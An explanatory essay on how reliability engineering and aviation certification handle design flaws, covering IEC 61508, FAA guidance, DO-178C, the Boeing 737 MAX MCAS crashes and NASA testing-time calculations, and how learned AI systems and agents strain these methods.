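# How reliability analysis treats design flaws, and what changes when an AI system's behaviour is not fixed at release

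## How a failure budget is made up, and where design flaws fit

Reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates how often a system will fail. It has traditionally studied parts that wear out or break, such as relays, pumps and valves. Analysts can calculate a failure rate for each type of part from the records of thousands of similar parts, then combine these rates into one for the whole machine.

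A design flaw, which is a mistake in a system's requirements, design, code or training, fits this scheme badly. It is present from the first day and causes failure whenever the right conditions arise, though no part has broken. In the 1970s designers concentrated on broken hardware, according to IEC (2022), an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main international standard on safety-related control systems. As systems grew more complex, design flaws needed much more of their attention. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that engineers wrote, raise this problem again, because their makers release them before anyone has specified or examined what they will do in many of the situations they will meet.

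### From a tolerable risk to a number for each part

A failure budget starts from what the IEC calls tolerable risk, the risk that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. Suppose a plant with no protection would have an accident that kills one person about once in ten years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 800 years. The protective system must then cut the frequency by a factor of 80, so it may fail on at most one in 80 of the occasions when it is needed. Engineers call such an occasion a demand, so the system's probability of failure on demand must be at most 1/80, or 0.0125.

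Other systems, such as an airliner's flight controls, work all the time, and their failure itself starts the accident. Their limit is a failure rate per hour. For catastrophic failures of a civil aircraft, it is 10⁻⁹, or one per billion flight hours.

Either kind of limit covers the whole system, and designers have to divide this risk budget among the parts. The commission's basic guide, IEC (2004), gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. A hazard analysis, the search for ways in which the machine could hurt someone, requires the protection to cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second when the cover rises by 5 mm or more. A risk assessment then establishes how dependable the protection must be, based on how severe the injury would be and how often somebody lifts the cover.

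Engineers divide the limit by drawing a fault tree. The unwanted event goes at the top, here a blade that is still turning one second after the cover lifts. The analyst writes its possible causes below it, then the causes of each of those, down to parts with known failure rates. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and their probabilities, if small, roughly add. An AND gate joins events that must happen together, and their probabilities multiply if the events are independent (one does not make another more likely).

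The blade guard's switch, circuit and brake can each defeat the guard alone, so they sit under an OR gate. If the guard's limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the designer might allow 10⁻⁷ for the switch and 2 × 10⁻⁷ each for the circuit and the brake. If no available brake meets that limit, the designer can fit two, so that the blade keeps turning only if both fail. If each brake fails on one stop in a thousand, both would fail together on one in a million.

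That million is correct only if the two brakes fail independently. Brakes made from the same drawing share any flaw in it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason.

### Why a program without any chance in it can fail by chance

*Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, compares the definitions of random hardware failure and systematic failure in the IEC 61508 standard. A random hardware failure happens at a random time and results from some form of degradation. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or similar factors can eliminate it. Replacing a cracked relay fixes the problem, but replacing a computer does not help if the new one runs the same faulty program. A technical report quoted in *Random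 Failure*, an entry in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, distinguishes the two kinds by probability, since a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 when its conditions are met.

Such a failure can still be given a probability, because the program's inputs come unpredictably from the outside world. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant that software reliability is in one sense meaningless, since a program either matches its specification or does not. But only a minority of inputs reach the flaw, so errors occur at random even though nothing in the program is random.

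Their model is simple. A program takes K inputs per hour, and each has the same probability p of triggering a failure. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is close to K × p × t when the result is small.

A controller that reads its sensors ten times a second takes 36,000 inputs an hour. If one input in a billion triggers a design flaw, the controller fails at a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in roughly three years of running. Engineers can put that figure in a fault tree next to a relay's failure rate.

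This figure is more fragile than the relay's, though, because p depends on both the program and its surroundings. If the program is moved to a place where the triggering inputs are common, p rises even if the code stays the same. A failure probability for software therefore holds only within an operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which engineers gathered their evidence. It does not apply to a novel condition, a situation that the specification, the tests or the training data did not represent.

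### What IEC 61508 counts

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and it is the basis for standards in machinery, process plants and nuclear power. It grades each safety function, such as the blade guard's stopping action, by a safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Risk reduction factor | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous or frequent use |
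|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The plant that needed a factor of 80 needs SIL 1. The guide assigns the blade guard SIL 2.

These levels nominally cover both random and systematic failures, since the IEC overview includes both when it defines safety integrity as a probability. But the calculation behind a claimed level covers only random hardware failures. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, an account by the safety consultancy exida, reports that the standards committee included random failures in the probabilistic analysis but excluded systematic ones because it thought a change could permanently fix a systematic failure. The standard gives a different reason in a note to its definitions,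 quoted by a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*. According to the note, engineers can quantify random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but not systematic failures, because "the events leading to them cannot easily be predicted".

The standard requires rigorous development methods instead of a failure probability for design flaws, an approach generally called development assurance. It prescribes techniques for specifying, designing, checking and modifying the system, and these become more rigorous as the SIL rises. A component has a grade called systematic capability, and one with grade 3 may be used in a SIL 3 function.

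Neither reason for leaving out the number shows that it is small. A permanent fix comes too late for the people hurt by the first failure, and a number that is hard to predict can still be large. Some evidence suggests that this one is not small. The IEC overview reproduces a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, so about two thirds of the primary causes were present before the system entered service. Changes after commissioning caused a further 20%, and operation and maintenance caused the rest. The sample is small, and shares of past incidents are not failure rates, but a budget covering only worn and broken parts would have left out most of the causes in these incidents.

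The large share for specification matters because verification can miss flaws in the specification. Verification shows that a system meets its written specification, while validation shows that the specification, and the system built to it, suit the real use. A technician with a stopwatch can verify that the blade stops within one second. If an operator's hand can reach the blade in 0.8 seconds, the guard will pass that test every time, but the blade can still injure someone. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) reserve "perfection" for software that will never suffer a critical failure. They avoid "correctness" because people judge it against detailed requirements, which are often wrong.

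### The sum with the flaw put back in

An analyst drawing a fault tree can leave out a design flaw, which in the calculation amounts to setting its probability to zero. Or the analyst can replace that probability with a process requirement, as IEC 61508 does. The calculated result is the same, but with the requirement, someone has examined how the engineers worked.

Analysts can also estimate the flaw's contribution. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) does this for digital controls in nuclear plants using BAHAMAS, a method suited to cases with little design or test data. Analysts pick a software failure, list its possible causes and link them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more likely. They treat the probability that the software contains undetected faults as a measure of how well it was developed, then multiply that probability by a ratio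 drawn from existing designs to get a failure probability. If the new software does not resemble those designs, the result may be badly off.

The logic under such estimates is a short piece of probability theory, and Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, spell it out. Software either contains a flaw that can cause the failure in question or it doesn't. If it doesn't, it never fails in that way, so that case contributes nothing. What remains is the probability that a flaw is present, multiplied by the probability of failure if it is. With the hardware added, the sum for the whole system is

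P(failure) ≈ P(random failure) + P(flaw present) × P(failure, given the flaw).

The two sides are only roughly equal because the sum leaves out the tiny chance that both things happen at once. The probability of being fault-free is an assessor's degree of belief that no such flaw exists, and P(flaw present) is one minus that probability.

Suppose a protection system has two channels, either of which can shut a plant down safely. Each fails at random on one demand in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. If their random failures are independent, both fail together with probability 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. Both channels run the same software, and the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that it contains a flaw that disables both channels on one demand in a million. This possible flaw adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ to the system's failure probability, a hundred times the random part, for a total of 1.01 × 10⁻⁸.

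A third channel of the same kind would cut the random part to 10⁻¹⁵ but barely change the total. The flaw's share would fall to 10⁻¹⁰ only if the assessor put the chance of a flaw at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, or showed that the conditions that trigger it arise a hundred times less often. An analysis that omits the flaw makes the system look a hundred times safer than the assessor believes it is.

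Giving each channel a different program helps, but the channels' failure probabilities still can't simply be multiplied. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some demands are intrinsically harder to handle than others, so when one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely than usual to fail too. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and coincident errors were far more common than independence would predict. They also consider two versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would fail together at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour if their failures were independent. If the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would still most likely show no joint failure.

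The 1% in the example is a different kind of number from the 10⁻⁵, because any particular program either has the flaw or lacks it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the 1% can be read as a frequency across all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same problem. In practice it is an assessor's degree of belief. If a fleet of such systems, all running the same software, meets 100 million demands, an average of 10⁻⁸ failures per demand gives one expected failure, leaving random failures aside. If failures came at a steady rate of 10⁻⁸, the chance of seeing none would be about 37%. Because the flaw is either in every system or in none, that chance is instead 99%, and in the remaining 1% of cases the fleet suffers something like a hundred failures, unless somebody finds and repairs the flaw after the first.

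Rushby and colleagues build on this pattern. A system's chance of handling every demand without a software failure never drops below the probability that the software is fault-free, however many demands it faces. One observed failure removes this lower bound. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), which calculates cautious predictions for software that has already failed, reports that the most cautious long-run prediction of that chance then tends to zero.

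### Three senses of "not fixed at release"

To use the sum, an assessor has to know what would count as a flaw and roughly how often the conditions that trigger it arise. Under IEC 61508, the assessor knows what counts as a flaw because the safety requirements "must be fully determined" before design begins, according to the IEC guide. The developers of a learned system often cannot determine the requirements fully in advance.

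The standard's third edition deals with part of the problem. It was still in development according to IEC (2026), after voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the draft that the British standards body BSI opened for comment, sorts AI software into technology classes. The standard applies to class I as it stands, and to class II only with additional requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the scope clause mentions only the hardware that runs the software, and safety integrity levels can still apply to that hardware. One part of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the examples of application, was at the committee-draft stage in April 2026.

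Saying that an AI system's behaviour is "not fixed at release" can mean any of three things, and each affects a different part of the failure budget.

They may mean a frozen model, a trained model whose internal numbers no longer change in use. The same input and the same random draws give the same output. But no specification defines how the model should respond in a novel condition, and nobody has examined how it does respond. Conventional software has untested inputs too, and the IEC guide accepts that testing all possible behaviour of a complex system is impossible in practice, but its engineers can read the rules they wrote and work out what a given input will do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods built for random failures do not uncover the design problems of such models, and that evaluating the risk of general-purpose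 models is intractable while nobody has defined the conditions they are for. Khlaaf proposes stating an operating domain first and assessing the risk inside it. Without one, it would be hard to defend any high probability that the model is fault-free, and the failure estimate would depend almost entirely on P(failure, given the flaw). That probability depends on how often novel conditions occur, and past records are a poor guide to it.

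Or they may mean a system that its makers change after release, through updates or further learning. An estimate of P(flaw present) applies to only one version. An update can remove a flaw for good, which was the committee's reason for not counting flaws. But the 20% of British incidents that began with changes after commissioning suggest that updates can also introduce new flaws. The formula for failures per hour also assumes that p is constant. If p varies, as Butler and Finelli point out, testers must estimate it again for each point in time, which makes an already hard problem harder.

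The remaining sense concerns agents, AI systems that act over many steps and whose conduct depends on their memory, tools and context. Even if an agent's model is frozen and its maker issues no updates, a note the agent stored on Monday can change how it acts on the same request on Tuesday. Butler and Finelli allow for something similar in ordinary software, where a flaw can corrupt a program's internal state and so spoil later outputs. An agent's state can include web pages, other people's messages and the results of its own earlier actions. Its inputs are then no longer independent draws from a stable environment, and one bad note in memory can affect every task that follows.

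## Civil aircraft: design errors are kept out of the calculated probability

Airliner makers work to one of the strictest limits on failure probability in engineering, and the guidance that sets this limit also covers design flaws. In the United States, that guidance is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply with regulation 25.1309 on the systems of large airplanes.

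### Where one in a billion comes from

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They go through each function of the airplane, ask what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned, and put each resulting "failure condition" in one of five classes. The class determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
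|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
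| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole working life of all airplanes of the type.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth came from aircraft systems. It concluded that Concorde's systems should cause less than one severe accident in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Analysing every hazard and adding up the results to check that total proved impractical. So the authority assumed that an airliner has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

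The limit therefore applies to each catastrophic condition, not to the whole airplane. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies for 30 years, a condition exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

A second, non-numerical requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight. The FAA exempts only failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, and it forbids engineers to use probabilities to justify an exemption.

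The calculation therefore mostly concerns combinations of failures. For example, a catastrophe might require a hidden failure, such as a failed backup valve, followed by a second failure that reveals it. If the chance that the backup has already failed is one in 1,000, the second failure may occur at most about once in a million hours to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

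### An error is not a failure

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from functioning as intended. It calls a design flaw a development error, and adds in a note to the definition of failure that errors "may cause failures or influence their effects but are not considered to be failures".

Engineers calculate the probability of a failure condition by combining the failures and events that lead to it. The calculation includes the failure rate of a pump that seizes, but has no term for a wrong line of code. The FAA offers its numbers only for contributors to a hazard that are "statistically controllable".

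Design errors are still part of the safety assessment. The FAA defines failure conditions as resulting from failures or errors, so the requirement to make catastrophes extremely improbable covers both. The FAA also expects every analysis to consider possible mistakes in requirements, design and implementation.

Design errors can invalidate the calculated probability, because two channels that share a flaw do not fail independently. Engineers therefore have to look for shared mistakes. If they can't show that two or more failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, and a single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

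How engineers deal with errors depends on how complex the system is. Under paragraph 5.3.4 of the circular, they can test a simple system exhaustively. A three-position valve controlled by two on-off switches, for example, has only 12 combinations. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many. A program with 64 on-off inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take more than half a million years to test at a million per second.

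For these systems, the maker can instead use development assurance, which means writing down the requirements, validating that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The worse the possible effect on the airplane, the more rigorous this work has to be.

In 2016 the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed adding the link between severity and rigour to its guidance on the same rule. Airbus objected that assigning a level of rigour is not a safety objective. EASA replied in its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) that for development errors the safety objective "is translated into a level of confidence in the development assurance process". The probability requirement "extremely improbable", for example, becomes Development Assurance Level A. But EASA withdrew the proposed text because several companies found it controversial to call this confidence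 a safety objective.

In its comment on the same proposal, Boeing said readers might infer a relationship between the probability of a failure and the assurance level. No formula relates the two. Level A work should make a flaw less likely to be present, which is one factor in the failure probability of a system that may contain a flaw. But nobody states how much less likely, and nobody estimates the other factor, which is how often the flaw would cause a failure if it were there.

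### What each software level adds

The levels for software come from DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. It lists objectives that the developer must meet and, for some of them, requires someone other than the author to do the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a software error | Objectives | Of these, checked independently | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
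| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | Plans, control of versions, and tests against the main requirements |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Detailed requirements, reviews of design and code, and tests that run every statement |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Tests that make every decision in the code come out both ways |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Tests that show the separate effect of each condition in a decision, and a check on any machine code that the source code does not account for |

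For example, suppose a program should push the nose down when three conditions are true: the autopilot is off, the flaps are up, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is above a limit. Level C needs only one test, with all three conditions true, so that the command runs. Level B also needs a test in which the command does not run. Level A needs four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false, to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

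Level A has only two objectives that Level B lacks. Much of its extra rigour comes from independent checking, which Level A requires for 30 objectives and Level B for 18.

Even thorough tests only check the program against its requirements. When engineers design the whole system, before those tests, they have to establish whether pushing the nose down in those three conditions is a good idea. The FAA recognises a separate industry guide, ARP4754, for that work.

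### Whether software should be exempt

Littlewood and Strigini argue that where engineers otherwise quantify risk, it is unreasonable to exempt software, and its makers should have to demonstrate rigorously that it meets its risk limit. They reason that a computer's limit is usually one share of a larger system's risk budget, so engineers cannot show that the larger system meets its limit without showing that the computer does too.

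The regulators' reply comes from DO-178A, the 1985 version of the software standard. Its drafting committee looked for ways to estimate the probability of errors that remain after verification, but concluded that no existing method gave figures trustworthy enough for certification. The standard therefore sets no numerical requirement for software errors.

Littlewood and Strigini agree that the methods are inadequate. Most of their paper explains why neither testing, proof nor a good development process could demonstrate a figure like 10⁻⁹. By their formula, even ten successes in ten earlier projects would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next one falls short. They reject the regulators' response of still requiring a very low probability of failure while accepting evidence that cannot establish it. At a minimum, they want analysts to calculate how the whole system's risk would change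 if the computer were less reliable than assumed. They also concede that ignoring design flaws was sometimes reasonable for older hardware, which was simple enough to be "almost certainly" correct and changed little from one model to the next.

The regulators are right that an invented number would be worse than none, since it would look like evidence. But that doesn't justify reading the calculated figure as the probability of a catastrophe. The British authority based its 10⁻⁷ on an estimated share of all severe accidents, some of which presumably began with design errors. It then divided the whole 10⁻⁷ among failure conditions whose probability engineers can calculate, leaving no allowance for design errors.

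The FAA defends the practice by pointing to its results. It says that its numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that they have stayed the same since Concorde because safety in service has remained acceptable with the numbers used alongside fail-safe design and engineering judgement. It also warns that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

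### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that an airplane can satisfy the calculation and still have a fatal design flaw. The MAX was a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, and Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. As originally delivered, it acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a single angle-of-attack sensor, on either side of the airplane, read above a limit. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds later.

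The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, took part in both foreign investigations and examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS. According to its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS to its full extent in normal flight as "major".

A major condition may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so under the major classification the function could depend on one sensor.

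Boeing chose the class because it assumed that pilots would readily notice the unwanted movement, immediately counter it with the controls, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the movement continued. That procedure includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance that manufacturers should assume a pilot acts immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls.

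Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but the test moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause this in a real flight. The pilots therefore did not experience the other warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off: the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

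On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had met the same fault on the airplane's previous flight. They worked out after several pushes that the airplane was trimming itself, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than its right. The crew apparently switched off the stabilizer motor too, but the airplane was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The recorded data suggest that the motor was on again shortly before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once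 more. All 157 people on board died.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sensor gives a false high reading once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is ten times better than a major condition requires, so the design passes. But if one crew in a hundred fails to recover, crashes occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophe. The calculation leaves out the crew's failure rate. Even in its 2024 circular, the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. If pilots can recognise the problem and the response doesn't overload them, engineers may treat the response as successful, which amounts to setting the crew's chance of failure to zero. Two of the three flights crashed, which is too small a sample to estimate the true chance of failure but enough to reject an assumption of zero.

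The MCAS software appears to have done what its design called for. Code that followed the three-condition rule exactly would pass all four Level A tests, because those tests supply an angle-of-attack reading without checking whether it is correct. In the terms used for the blade guard, engineers could have verified MCAS perfectly and still failed to validate it. The hazard class determines the numerical limit and also helps determine how rigorous development must be, so a single decision to assign too mild a class weakens both safeguards.

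The FAA also commissioned an international review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with members from NASA and ten aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, turning a "relatively benign system" into a much more aggressive one. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after a revision in March 2016, and Boeing left the hazard class unchanged.

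Because the MAX was a modified 737, only the changed parts and the areas they affected needed a new assessment. The JATR found that Boeing and the FAA followed this rule, and that it worked for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects or for how pilots would deal with them. Its chairman wrote to the FAA that complying with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". In a later review, the FAA (2021) listed using a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second.

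Including a probability for design errors would probably not have prevented the MAX crashes. The flaw was in a judgement about severity, which engineers make before they calculate anything. The same engineers, with the same beliefs about pilots, would have estimated the probability of a design error, and their estimate would have looked small. The JATR also found that the certification had applied some existing methods for judging human factors and system integration only partly or not at all, so some of the blame lies with how people used the rules.

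The 2024 circular addresses this, partly on instructions Congress gave in 2020. Where a design relies on the crew to act on a warning, the FAA now expects the maker to verify that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The maker should also consider what happens if they act wrongly or not at all. If pilots can't perform the action satisfactorily, the maker has to change the task or the system.

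### Long experience with designs that change slowly

If neither the calculation nor the development process can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, something else must explain why airliners crash so rarely. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, proposes an explanation in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. He argues that tests and models stop being useful long before they reach the reliability airliners achieve. To build something that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to foresee what might happen in 10,000 hours. Each tenfold increase in reliability requires them to foresee events ten times rarer, and makes it more likely that they have missed something important. Yet the accident record suggests that airliners' critical systems go more than a billion hours between failures.

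In Downer's account, the industry achieved this by learning from experience. It investigated crashes and near misses at great expense, accepted findings of fault, and used each failure to correct what the tests had missed. Much of this work is routine. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how airlines report delays, diversions and maintenance problems to the manufacturer, which then changes the design and issues bulletins for airplanes already in service. These lessons carry over to the next model only if it resembles the last one. Manufacturers therefore kept the basic design stable, and often delayed or gave up new materials and technologies that could have given them a commercial advantage.

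The FAA partly supports Downer by citing the service record to defend its numbers. But the agency also credits fail-safe design, and the record can't be used to separate the effect of redundancy from that of a stable design, because modern airliners have had both. The MAX does not fit Downer's main claim well, because Downer calls its flaws avoidable, while the argument about the limits of testing concerns flaws that competent engineers could not have foreseen. It better fits Downer's point that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications but can never perfectly define a light modification.

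The argument also depends on a very large number of flight hours. The fleet that Littlewood and Strigini describe, 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, would fly about 100 million hours. Billions of hours of experience have to come from many types of airliner over decades, and that experience counts towards a new type only as far as the new type is similar. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They accept that a series of small improvements, each left in service long enough to build up a record, could in principle lead to very high reliability. But they cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

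Software that changes quickly can accumulate operating hours much faster than an airliner. A million copies running around the clock would pass a billion hours in six weeks, but those hours would all come from one version. If the maker releases a new version every two months, and each may respond differently to any input, one version's record is weak evidence about the next. This is a particular problem for learned systems, because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

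Investigation takes time too, and the flawed design stays in service meanwhile. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told crews how to handle a runaway stabilizer. Boeing began work on new software, but the original MCAS was still in use when the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened four months later. A maker that wanted to rely on experience, as the airlines have, would need to keep each version in service long enough to learn from it and keep the next one similar enough for the lessons to apply.

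## Six NASA test programs: how much testing a small number would need

Aviation regulators set no numerical limit for software errors because they did not trust any method of estimating them. The most direct method is to run the program under realistic conditions and count its failures. In 1993 Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take for a system whose probability of failure in a 10-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹.

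### Waiting for a failure

A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers who run one copy until it fails should therefore expect to wait 1,141,550 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

A single failure is also weak evidence. Suppose the testers want to distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one that fails ten times as often, and they accept a 5% risk of rejecting the good one. If they stop at the first failure, they will pass the bad system more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the risk of passing the bad system to about 1% but triples the expected time, to 342 years with 10,000 copies.

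### Program A1 and its 23 bugs

Testers usually repair bugs as they find them, and engineers can also use the record of these repairs to predict how often the repaired program will fail. They do this by fitting a formula, called a reliability growth model, to the record. If the trend is regular enough, they might be able to estimate a failure rate too low to measure in the time available for testing.

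Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an experiment that Boeing ran for NASA. Nagel and Skrivan (1982) reported the experiment in *Software reliability*. Two programmers, A and B, each wrote solutions to three problems, and A1 is programmer A's solution to problem 1. Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984) describe the method in *Software Reliability*, a follow-up that tested six more programs. A computer fed each program random inputs and compared the outputs with those of an older program that had been in use for some time. When the program failed, the experimenters fixed the bug and continued. Later they restored the original program with its bugs and started again with new random inputs.

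These repetitions let them estimate how often each bug caused a failure. The rates differed widely between bugs, which contradicted many of the growth models then in use. The logarithm of the program's failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as they removed bugs. Dunham and Pierce later found roughly the same pattern in radar-tracking software.

For A1, the data cover six bugs:

| Bug | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
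|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure per input | 0.98 | 0.107 | 0.0026 | 0.0021 | 0.0012 | 0.00077 |

The best straight line through the logarithms is

ln(p) = 0.2358 − 1.415 × n,

where n is the number of the bug and p the failure probability per input. According to this line, each repair makes the program about four times as reliable.

The target also has to be a probability per input. A flight computer that takes ten inputs a second takes 360,000 in ten hours, so the limit of 10⁻⁹ per mission becomes 10⁻⁹ / 360,000, or about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted line, the 24th bug is the first to fall below this limit, at 2.28 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the testers must find and remove the first 23.

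Bug 23 would cause a failure about once in 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The growth model saves so little time because the last bug testers must remove is almost as rare as the failures they are allowed to leave. In A1 each bug is about four times rarer than the one before, so the last one can occur at most about four times as often as the limit allows. Finding it takes at least a quarter of the 1.1 million years that plain testing would need. The calculation also assumes the line stays straight, but the six measured points span three orders of magnitude and the target lies eleven orders of magnitude below the last point.

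### Systems that seldom receive an input

Test time depends on how many inputs a mission contains and how long each one takes to test. A system with few inputs has fewer chances to fail, so it can tolerate a higher failure probability per input. If testers can also run the inputs without waiting for them to arrive naturally, test time falls quickly.

Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a minute would need 1,900 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A system with one input an hour would need about 32 years, one with an input a day 1.3 years, and one with an input a month 16 days. So testing can establish even a very small failure probability for some systems with infrequent inputs.

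Flight controls need about ten inputs a second and cannot be slowed down, so they are not among these systems. Butler and Finelli add that slower systems usually do more computing per input, and that checking whether an answer is right can take longer than producing it. Growth models help somewhat more with slower systems, but not enough. For a system with one input a minute and a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, finding the last bug that must be fixed in A1 would still take 42 years with tests running a thousand times faster than real use.

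The exception matters more when the limit is less strict. A shutdown system that is allowed to fail on one demand in 10,000 needs only tens of thousands of tests, and 30,000 tests take about three weeks at a minute each.

### Why debugging yields less and less

A1 was a small experimental program, but large systems show the same slowing down. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After certain failures, a growth model estimated the mean time to the next one:

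| Failures so far | Total running time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 393 | 32 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896 | 63 |

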